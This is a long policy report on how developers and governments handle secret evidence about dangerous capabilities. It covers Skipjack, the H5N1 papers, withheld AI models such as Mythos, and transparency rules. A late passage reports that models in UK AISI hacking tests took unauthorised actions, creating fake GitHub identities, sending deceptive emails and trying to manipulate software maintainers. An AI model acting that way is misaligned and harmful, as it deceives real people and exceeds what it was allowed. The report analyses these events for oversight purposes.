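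The other way to break the cipher is a shortcut that exploits some flaw in the design, and outsiders most needed the panel to check for this. Its members said they could not match the NSA's own evaluation, because that would take many years of work. They mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, but they also ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer to see whether the output looked random, searched for keys that might make the cipher easier to break, and studied whether differential cryptanalysis, a known method of attack, would work. They found no significant risk of a shortcut.

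A sceptic had reasons to discount this verdict. The panel relied heavily on the NSA's account of its own work, NSA staff helped to program and run the tests, and one member, David Maher of AT&T, was working on a telephone device that used the chip. These facts cast doubt on the panel's independence but do not show that it made a mistake, and it seems to have been right about the cipher. The government published Skipjack in June 1998. After a week's study, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues could break a version without three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations (a basic step for combining bits), as described in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998). They had not broken Skipjack itself, but the result suggests that its safety margin was thinner than the panel's verdict implied.

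The trouble came from the part of the system that the panel had not yet assessed. The president had offered the panel access to the cipher's details, but it chose to review the whole system, including the escrow agents and the access field, because a user's security depends on all of it. Much of the escrow system was still being designed, so the panel left it for a later report and published its verdict on the cipher alone.

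In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way around the access field. A receiving device checked that the field was genuine using a 16-bit checksum, which a random field would match about once in 65,536 tries. A user could generate random fields until one passed. The other device would then accept the message, and the police would find nothing useful in the field. The search took long enough to be awkward for a live telephone call. But the government had classified Skipjack partly to prevent people from using the cipher without police access, and Blaze had shown how to do so without needing to know how it worked.

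The panel had answered its question correctly, but the system still had a serious flaw. Something similar could happen with AI if a reviewer confirms that a model's biology scores are accurate when the real doubt is whether the test resembles making a weapon. A trusted reviewer's statement is much more useful if it lists what the reviewer did not examine. Brickell and colleagues stated these limits clearly in their first paragraph, but an official promoting Clipper could quote only the verdict on the cipher.

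The panel's secret evidence also supported a claim of safety rather than danger. A developer who asks the public to trust private tests showing that a model is safe to release is in a position closer to the NSA's than to Warren's. Nobody had to use the system, and the administration said in a statement circulated by EFF, a digital-rights group, that it would not propose new laws to limit encryption.

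The wider argument over how far the government should control encryption continued, and officials held classified information about what the police and intelligence agencies stood to lose. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported on encryption policy as a whole. Most of its members had security clearance. The committee concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified material, because the secret details mattered to particular operations but were not essential to the broad choices. This is much stronger evidence than the same claim from an outsider, because the members who had seen the secrets had no obvious reason to play down their importance.

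The committee's conclusion applies best to general rules for AI, such as who should bear the burden of proof or whether developers must submit to testing. It applies less well to a decision to restrict one particular model. That decision can depend on a single fact, such as whether the model gets beginners past the hard step, which people cannot work out by reasoning alone.

A cipher is also much easier to review than an AI model. Skipjack was a fixed procedure, and everyone agreed what breaking it would mean. A model's measured abilities depend on how well the testers prompt it, and further training can change them. The government could eventually settle the argument about Skipjack by publishing the cipher and letting cryptographers attack it. Publishing a model's weights would also let everyone check the claim that the model is too dangerous to release, but if the claim were true, the dangerous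 model would already be public.

### The bird flu papers

The Federation of American Scientists told Warren in 1979 that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that scientists ought not to publish, and also raise policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. In 2011 a US advisory board decided that this had happened. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. About 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely spread between people. Flu researchers often use ferrets as a stand-in for people, so the experiments suggested that H5N1 could become able to spread easily between people.

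The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the government, read both papers before publication. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. In December 2011 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the board's nonbinding advice to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board's members wrote in *Science* the next month that the recommendation was unanimous and that they knew of no precedent for it in the life sciences.

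The NIH also said that the government was working on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. The plan depended on this because the dangerous details were also useful to health officials who monitor H5N1 in birds and people and wanted to know which mutations to look for. Many of these officials worked in countries where the virus was circulating.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. Some of them said that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. The group also saw no quick way to get the details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. It agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given the urgent needs of public health. The group's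 preference for openness is not surprising, since it included people directly involved in the research and treated the matter mainly as a public health question. But reading both versions was a good test of the redactions, and an AI developer could copy it by asking cleared experts whether they can fill the gaps in a redacted report.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. By then Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, and members had also received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on the spread of the virus. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

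Access to the secret evidence did not settle the question even among experts. The majority and the minority read the same paper and disagreed about what it showed. The majority thought that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so nobody could quickly use the paper to make a weapon. The minority thought that Fouchier's altered viruses did spread through the air and seemed as lethal as the strain they came from, and that the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not spot a dangerous strain in time.

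The wording of the choice also affected the vote. Michael Osterholm, a flu expert who voted with the minority, complained in a letter that officials had designed the agenda to produce the result. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* quotes him as calling it "one-sided", though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. CIDRAP is a research centre at the University of Minnesota, and Osterholm was its director. According to CTV News, he objected that members had heard how useful the papers would be for surveillance but had no briefing on how well surveillance worked. NIH rejected the charge that it had slanted the agenda, as CIDRAP reported in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

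His complaint about the options is harder to dismiss. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that officials had in effect ruled out sharing the details with vetted experts, which left only full publication or none. If so, the 12 votes don't show how many members thought full publication was the best policy, since some may only have thought it better than no publication. The majority and the minority both told the government that a system for controlled sharing was badly needed.

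In April 2012 Francis Collins, the NIH's director, accepted the board's advice on both papers. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) cited the new information in the papers, the unpublished data and "relevant security information". The public could read the revised papers once the journals printed them but could not see the briefing, so undisclosed evidence had helped to justify publication too.

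No known attack has used the papers since, but this is little evidence that the majority was right, because such attacks would be rare even if the minority was right. The WHO group's practical judgement has better support, since nobody had a workable system for sharing the details when the decision had to be made. The board's first recommendation failed because it relied on a mechanism that did not yet exist, a problem that had little to do with how dangerous the papers were.

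In the four months between the NIH's announcement and Collins's decision, the researchers clarified their findings, and the board saw more data and changed its advice. Meanwhile, surveillance teams waited for information that the government itself considered valuable. Warren had argued that people can reverse a mistaken restriction but not a mistaken publication, and in this case they did reverse the restriction. A developer that holds back a closed model can likewise decide to release it later.

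Biological evidence is an easier problem for AI developers than it was for the flu researchers. Public health laboratories in many countries needed to know the mutations, but very few people need to read a model's answers to questions about making a pathogen, and a developer can show them to a handful of reviewers in a secure room. Evidence about hacking is closer to the bird flu case. If a model finds flaws in widely used software, everyone who maintains that software needs the details to fix it. Before announcing the flaws, a developer would have to decide who gets the details, how, and how soon.

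## What have developers shown when they held a model back?

Anthropic had to settle those questions in April 2026, when its model Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in widely used software. It gave the model only to a small group of organisations. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, no major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public since 2019, when OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2. Between those two cases, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to everyone but blocked some of what it could do. The companies' evidence in these cases differed a lot in amount and kind.

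### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, but held back the full version. The company said people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It published a paper, sample passages and the smallest version of the model, then released two larger versions in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

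Most of the public evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous consisted of samples of its output. Anyone could read them and see how fluent the model was, but OpenAI had not tested whether a propagandist would do better with GPT-2 than without it, which would now be called its marginal uplift. The restriction was also becoming less effective by August, when two researchers at Brown University published a copy about the same size as the model OpenAI was still withholding.

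The delay gave OpenAI and outside partners time to study how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any misuse, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs thresholds for dangerous abilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. All its earlier models had run under level 2 (ASL-2), which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 (ASL-3) is meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

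Anthropic applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4. Under it, separate AI filters check users' prompts and the model's answers as they appear and block a narrow class of weapons information. The filters are meant to stop long chains of help that would let people do more on a weapons project than they could without AI, not single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

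Anthropic wrote at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed level 3 protections. Its policy requires the higher level unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, and allows it to apply more protection than it is sure a model needs. It said it might remove or adjust the measures if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required level 3, but that the company had started preparing because it expected that a model soon might.

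Anthropic later gave slightly more detail. It wrote that Opus 4 had done better on the company's tests, so Anthropic "could no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop such weapons.

Anthropic also had evidence that sounds stronger than this, from trials that measured how much a version of the model without the new safeguards would help a novice trying to create a biological weapon. Biosecurity experts graded the results. According to *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level than both Google search and earlier models. In Anthropic's published report on the model, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as people who had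 only the internet.

Anthropic had measured an improvement but said it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. Both can be true, because a better plan on paper may not produce anything in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues' small laboratory trial found no clear advantage for novices that summer. McCaslin and colleagues single out Anthropic's planning trial as the kind of test that can be very informative but loses value if outsiders cannot scrutinise how it worked.

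Critics objected less to the decision than to the policy behind it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. When it released Opus 4, its policy did not publicly define level 4, yet the company announced that it had ruled out the need for that level. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels to describe increasingly strict safeguards. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its current rules, but it does little to reassure anyone who wanted the 2023 rules to bind the company, because Anthropic made the revision itself.

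The level 3 protections cover chemical weapons, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight companies, found that Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, concentrated on biology and did not evaluate chemical risk. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a risk may have found worrying evidence, or it may not have tested for that risk.

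### Finding uplift and failing to rule it out

"We found uplift" means that the extra help from the model is real and at least as large as some amount that matters, whereas "we cannot rule it out" means only that the tests have not excluded an effect of that size. The invented laboratory from the start of this report can show how much more evidence the first claim needs.

Suppose the laboratory decided before its study that ten percentage points of marginal uplift would justify holding the new model back. With 30 volunteers on each model, the new one beat the older one by about 37 points, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 58 points. The whole interval is above ten, so the laboratory can say that it found uplift.

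Suppose instead that it had tested nine people, three in each group, and that one succeeded with the older model and two with the new one. The gap would still be 33 points, but the interval would run from about 42 points in the older model's favour to the largest gain possible. The usual formula is unreliable with so few people, but better methods give an interval that is nearly as uninformative. The laboratory could truthfully say that it cannot rule out a large uplift. It could say the same if nobody in either group had succeeded, because a study with three people per group can rule out very little.

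Ruling out uplift takes the most participants. If 13% of beginners could really complete the step with either model, and the same number succeeded in each group, the laboratory would need about 90 people per group before the top of the confidence interval fell below ten percentage points. That is three times as many as it needed to detect the large effect.

Developers therefore tend to rely on cheaper tests, which can rule out danger but can't establish it. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. Answering such questions is much easier than helping someone at a bench, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks the dangerous skill. A score above 60% is very weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the developer needs harder tests. As models improve, they pass all the easy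 tests, and a developer that relied on those tests can no longer rule out the danger, though it hasn't found any uplift either. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position with Opus 4.

A developer that says it cannot rule out a danger can still give readers evidence to check. It can publish its threshold, the tests that used to rule the danger out, the model's scores on them, and the result that would change its mind, all without publishing dangerous answers. A developer that says it found uplift must also explain why success on the test would carry over to a real attack, which is much harder to do safely in public.

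Both claims depend on a definition of how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' safety policies, and no company reached 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often rely on words that nobody could measure, such as "severe" or "acceptable". Even if a developer publishes all of a model's scores, the public cannot tell how close the model came to such a threshold.

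### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made much stronger claims about Mythos than about Opus 4. Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April that the model had uncovered thousands of serious software flaws, and that no major operating system or web browser was free of them. It also said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws. It planned to share the model with members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike, so they could secure important software.

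Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, told Axios (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026) that Mythos could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". That is a forecast, whereas "thousands" is a count of what the company says the model did. The public could not check either figure in April.

Anthropic still published a system card for Mythos, a technical report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In it, Anthropic describes Mythos as its most capable frontier model and explains why it decided against general release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card is 244 pages long and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

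Anthropic mainly withheld the details of the software flaws. vibecodehq's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos*, a blog post that summarises the company's technical report, says that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and that Anthropic published hashes (cryptographic commitments that can later prove a hidden document existed) in place of the details. This is a strong reason for secrecy, since an attacker could use the details immediately, but it lasts only until the software's owners have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix. Anthropic can then publish the details. A laboratory that withholds a route to a pathogen may never be able to publish it safely.

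Anthropic's choice of test created much of this secrecy. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that the company had first measured Mythos by having it search for novel "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. This test is very realistic, but each flaw the model finds is a dangerous secret. A test on already-fixed flaws would give results that anyone could inspect, but would leave some doubt about whether the model had read about them in training.

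Outsiders then tried to check what they could. Stanislav Fort, a security researcher, tested whether eight cheap models with open weights could find a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured. All eight did, according to Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models, and concludes that the size of the advance is unclear. The two reports are close to a single piece of evidence, because Fort is Aisle's chief scientist.

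The finding matters because, if attackers could find the same flaws with a model that is free to download, Mythos would add little to their abilities and restricting it would achieve little. But Aisle says it isolated the relevant code before showing it to the models. Finding a flaw in a few hundred preselected lines is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, and that search is a large part of what Anthropic says Mythos does.

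Anthropic also worried more about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. They call this ability a step change over earlier models and one of the main reasons for the limited release. An experiment in which other models only have to spot the flaw cannot refute that claim. The critics would need to have the public models try to build working attacks on the same targets and compare the results with Mythos's.

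flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile reading of the system card, went after the evidence on exploits. Its main target is a test in which Mythos attacked the Firefox web browser. By the card's own description, the model faced only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, inside a test harness "without the browser's process sandbox" and other layers of defence. Nor had Mythos found the bugs. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had discovered the 50 categories of crash that the testers handed over.

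The first criticism is good. An attacker has to get past the sandbox, so success without it overstates what Mythos could do to a person browsing the web. The second is weaker. Giving a model the bug is a sensible way to measure whether it can turn a bug into an attack, and it gives any other model the same starting point. The blog's verdict that the security story is all marketing goes well beyond both points. Still, the critic made them without any secret information, using page 50 of a document that Anthropic had chosen to publish.

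Some of the suspicion is about motive, since calling a product "too dangerous to sell" also flatters it. That is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Scientific American found experts who agreed that the model's abilities mattered but doubted the most alarming claims, which fairly summarizes what the public evidence supported.

Schneier on Security raises another objection, which would hold even if every claim were true. Any one company has limited staff, money and expertise and will miss things. If it misses a flaw in the software that runs a hospital, the people harmed will have had no say. On this view, a developer should not decide alone whether to release or withhold a powerful model.

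The restriction was also unlikely to stay unique for long. Axios reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a few companies, and Schneier on Security mentions that OpenAI then kept GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public for the same reason. According to vibecodehq, Anthropic described Mythos's hacking skills as a by-product of general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, other companies' models will acquire the same skills as they improve, and a developer that justified a restriction by comparing its model with those available in April would have to keep repeating the comparison.

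### Who makes the cuts

In each of these cases the developer decided what to leave out. It had run most of the tests, it knew which results were awkward, and nobody outside the company had to approve the removals. One partial exception is SecureBio, which tests models before their release and has published reports separately from the developers, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The companies' stated rules for these cuts are loose. As McCaslin and colleagues quote them, Anthropic promises to release key information about its evaluations "not including sensitive details", without saying what makes a detail sensitive. OpenAI promises to release the scope of its tests, the results, its reasoning and anything else that was decisive "in the decision to deploy". That promise is fuller, but it concerns models that OpenAI releases. A company that shelves a model has made no comparable promise to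 explain why, so it can withhold reasons that are dangerous to publish, but also reasons that are weak.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and any developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for the secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years.

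The requirement to justify redactions is the most useful part. Trade secrets and threats to public safety are equally valid grounds under the law, but a developer has to say which one it is relying on, so readers can weigh a commercial reason differently from a safety one. Enforcement is weak because no official routinely receives the unredacted text to check whether the stated reason is true. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

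In the European Union, the regulator receives more information than the public. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require them to give a reason for each removal, so readers may not know that anything is missing.

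The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 let developers redact their published safety protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets or people's privacy, but state officials could request a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

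People willing to let an informed authority decide will prefer the European arrangement, since at least one official body can compare the summary with the full report. California's law is more useful to those who give weight only to published evidence, because the cuts are visible and come with reasons. None of these laws specifies which parts of an uplift study are too dangerous to publish. They set out acceptable grounds for withholding material and leave the developer to apply them.

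### What a good report would contain

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, gives much more detailed guidance. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. McCaslin and colleagues drafted the standard with advice from 23 experts, some from the leading AI companies, and changed or dropped criteria that these experts flagged as sensitive.

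STREAM does not deduct points from developers who give hazardous details to an independent party instead of the public, as long as they say so and publish that party's statement. The rule covers how to acquire a weapon or complete a critical step in an attack, little-known facts about a particular pathogen, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and proof that the testers tried hard enough.

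The standard scores how well a developer reports a test, so a clear account of a bad test can get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. The standard also covers only benchmarks (sets of test questions) in chemistry and biology, and excludes the human uplift studies that would best support a claim of danger.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports from the spring of 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the 28 criteria as 23 because some are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by software. At least one report met 16 of these at least in part, and eight in full. The reporting on individual tests was much less complete. The best-reported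 test in the Opus 4 document met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini document met five of 19.

All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. None of them published an example question from a benchmark or a full account of how the testers had prompted the model, and none said what result would prove its conclusion wrong. Publishing a full account of the prompting could be dangerous, and so might publishing an example question, although a developer can black out the name of the pathogen. Stating what result would prove the conclusion wrong is not hazardous. Leaving it out matters most when a company says it cannot rule something out, because nobody can then tell when the company would be able to rule it out.

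Other omissions also had nothing to do with danger. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model.

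A test's format can hide a model's progress on a dangerous skill, as it did in OpenAI's public report. There, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which they must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. This wasn't concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out.

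Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, including specific steps in making one. Reed and colleagues could not tell from that description whether the questions tested the model's recall of facts or its ability to plan. The danger of revealing the questions is a plausible reason for saying little about them, but Reed and colleagues argue that one partly redacted example would have been enough to tell.

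All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading against their own standard, which did not exist when the companies wrote the reports. They graded most tests independently before comparing results, and they sent them to the companies for objections. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so the average developer was probably doing worse.

### How many developers report risk tests at all

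*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes to the test, since 55 of the questions were new and some of the old ones had become stricter.

Twelve of the 13 companies had published tests of what their models do well. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Five named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Google is not among the four, even though Reed and colleagues found enough in its Gemini report to grade. This may be because the index credits only results that appear with the model.

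One company, IBM, had published a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat. To earn the index's point for this, a company must release its code and prompts, but prompts that test weapons knowledge may be among the most dangerous parts of an evaluation. A company can therefore be right to accept a zero. Publishing was also easier for IBM if its model, Granite 3.3, was too weak to give alarming answers. The index was not designed to distinguish companies that withheld this material out of prudence from those that withheld it for other reasons.

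The same excuse does not apply to the nine companies that reported no risk results at release, because a pooled score helps an attacker very little. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason, since good results on capability tests help sell a model, whereas publishing its risks could expose the company to lawsuits from people the model harms. They also found that Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security to justify silence on other questions, disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights from theft to earn the point.

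## What has the US government kept secret about its model testing?

The US government also tests AI models, and during 2026 it told the public less and less about the findings and rules of its testing. The findings are what a test showed about a particular model, and they may include a working attack. The rules include which models the programme covers, what developers hand over and who decides. An attacker would rarely gain much from reading the rules, but developers, legislators and voters need them to judge whether the programme is fair. Most of the disputes in 2026 were about the rules.

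### Nuclear tests and a shelved study

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal, has tested since 2024 whether Anthropic's Claude models give dangerous help with nuclear weapons. Officials have a strong reason to keep the findings secret. Judging the models' answers requires knowledge of restricted data, the legal category at issue in Morland's hydrogen bomb case, so a transcript with the mistakes marked could teach weapons design. Anthropic said in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 that it did not publish the results and that the agency gave it only high-level metrics and guidance, so the company had to take much of the evidence about its own model on trust.

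In August 2025 Anthropic publicly announced a safeguard that came out of this work, a filter developed jointly with the NNSA that separates worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. That figure doesn't show whether Claude without the filter would help anyone build a weapon, or whether Claude would help more than other models.

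The NNSA could publish a one-line verdict on each model. But if it cleared five models in a row and then declined to comment on the sixth, everyone could guess what it had found. The agency therefore has a reason to withhold good results, in case it later needs to withhold a bad one.

The government had much weaker grounds for withholding a 2024 study. That October, a few dozen AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, never published its report on the exercise. Wired reported in August 2025 that the researchers had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data, and had exposed shortcomings in NIST's guidance on testing. According to Wired's unnamed sources, officials withheld the report and other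 AI documents because they feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

Some of the 139 techniques might have helped people misuse those systems. But NIST could have removed them and published the rest, including the criticism of its guidance, which would have been useful to anyone testing a model. If Wired's sources are right, NIST withheld the results for political reasons, starting before the new president took office.

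### The order of 2 June

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would hand over new models before deploying them, so that CAISI could look for security flaws. Six days later the announcement was gone from the department's website. Reuters found no explanation, and neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to its questions (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026).

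Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from June, cites people familiar with the matter who said White House officials had instructed CAISI to remove the announcement of the agreements while they completed an executive order. News organisations had already covered the agreements, so removing the announcement could not have kept anything from an attacker. The officials seem to have wanted control over the timing and the message.

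President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that defends civilian government networks. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. The order gave these agencies 60 days to do two things.

US agencies had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess how good AI models are at hacking and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

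They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model is covered. A developer would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would choose those partners with the government. The order does not classify this framework. It also disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licence or approval requirement for new models.

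The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. A realistic test of hacking may contain working attacks on real software, and the choice of tasks could show an adversary what the NSA considers difficult, which comes close to revealing intelligence methods. Secrecy also protects the test itself, as it does for Scale AI's chemistry questions.

The threshold is a rule, so keeping it secret is harder to justify, though Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that it is classified as well. A developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it, which is a real problem, but the order allows officials to share the assessments with developers. The companies with the strongest motive to game the threshold may therefore be the most likely to see it, while outsiders cannot tell whether a newly released model scored below it or was never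 submitted.

### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally. As a civilian agency, it had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers. In September 2025, for example, it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

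Hazard does not explain this secrecy about findings well. Officials could have cut any dangerous pages or held back particular reports. Instead, they stopped all the assessments, although the order's classified process covers only hacking ability and CAISI also deals with biological weapons and other threats.

The halt reportedly happened because agencies were still setting up the new process. But some officials told the Wall Street Journal they saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Others were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was "doing excellent work".

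All of this comes from unnamed people, some of whom were on the losing side of a dispute over who does the testing. The evidence for the halt is stronger than the evidence for any account of its motive. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described CAISI as still testing but sidelined. It also said that the companies' reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have passed on its findings privately, so the reports don't prove that it found nothing.

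The British institute's work suggests how much a government tester can publish. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that two models took against real people and organisations during hacking tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software.

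The finding embarrassed the institute as well as the developers, because its staff had given the models internet access and turned off important safety filters. The institute could still report the number and kinds of actions. An attacker would have learned very little from that, since fake accounts and deceptive emails are old tricks.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft, and officials went through the finished document with a group of companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details.

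Some details of the framework leaked that week. Axios' *Scoop*, citing people briefed on the meetings, describes a covered model as one with closed weights, state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework apparently doesn't clearly define the last two terms. It excludes open models and doesn't restrict them after release. Various officials, rather than a single office, conduct the review, and they keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

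Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan thinks this may mean the developer's own employees. If so, a company that volunteers a model would have to restrict its own use of the model for up to a month, a serious commitment for companies that use unreleased models internally. If the sentence refers to government employees, it is an ordinary security precaution. Anyone with the text could presumably tell which is meant, and the answer would not help an attacker.

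The White House gave several reasons for not publishing. The official who spoke to Axios said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy also cited national security and said the document was still evolving. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* adds the argument that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information.

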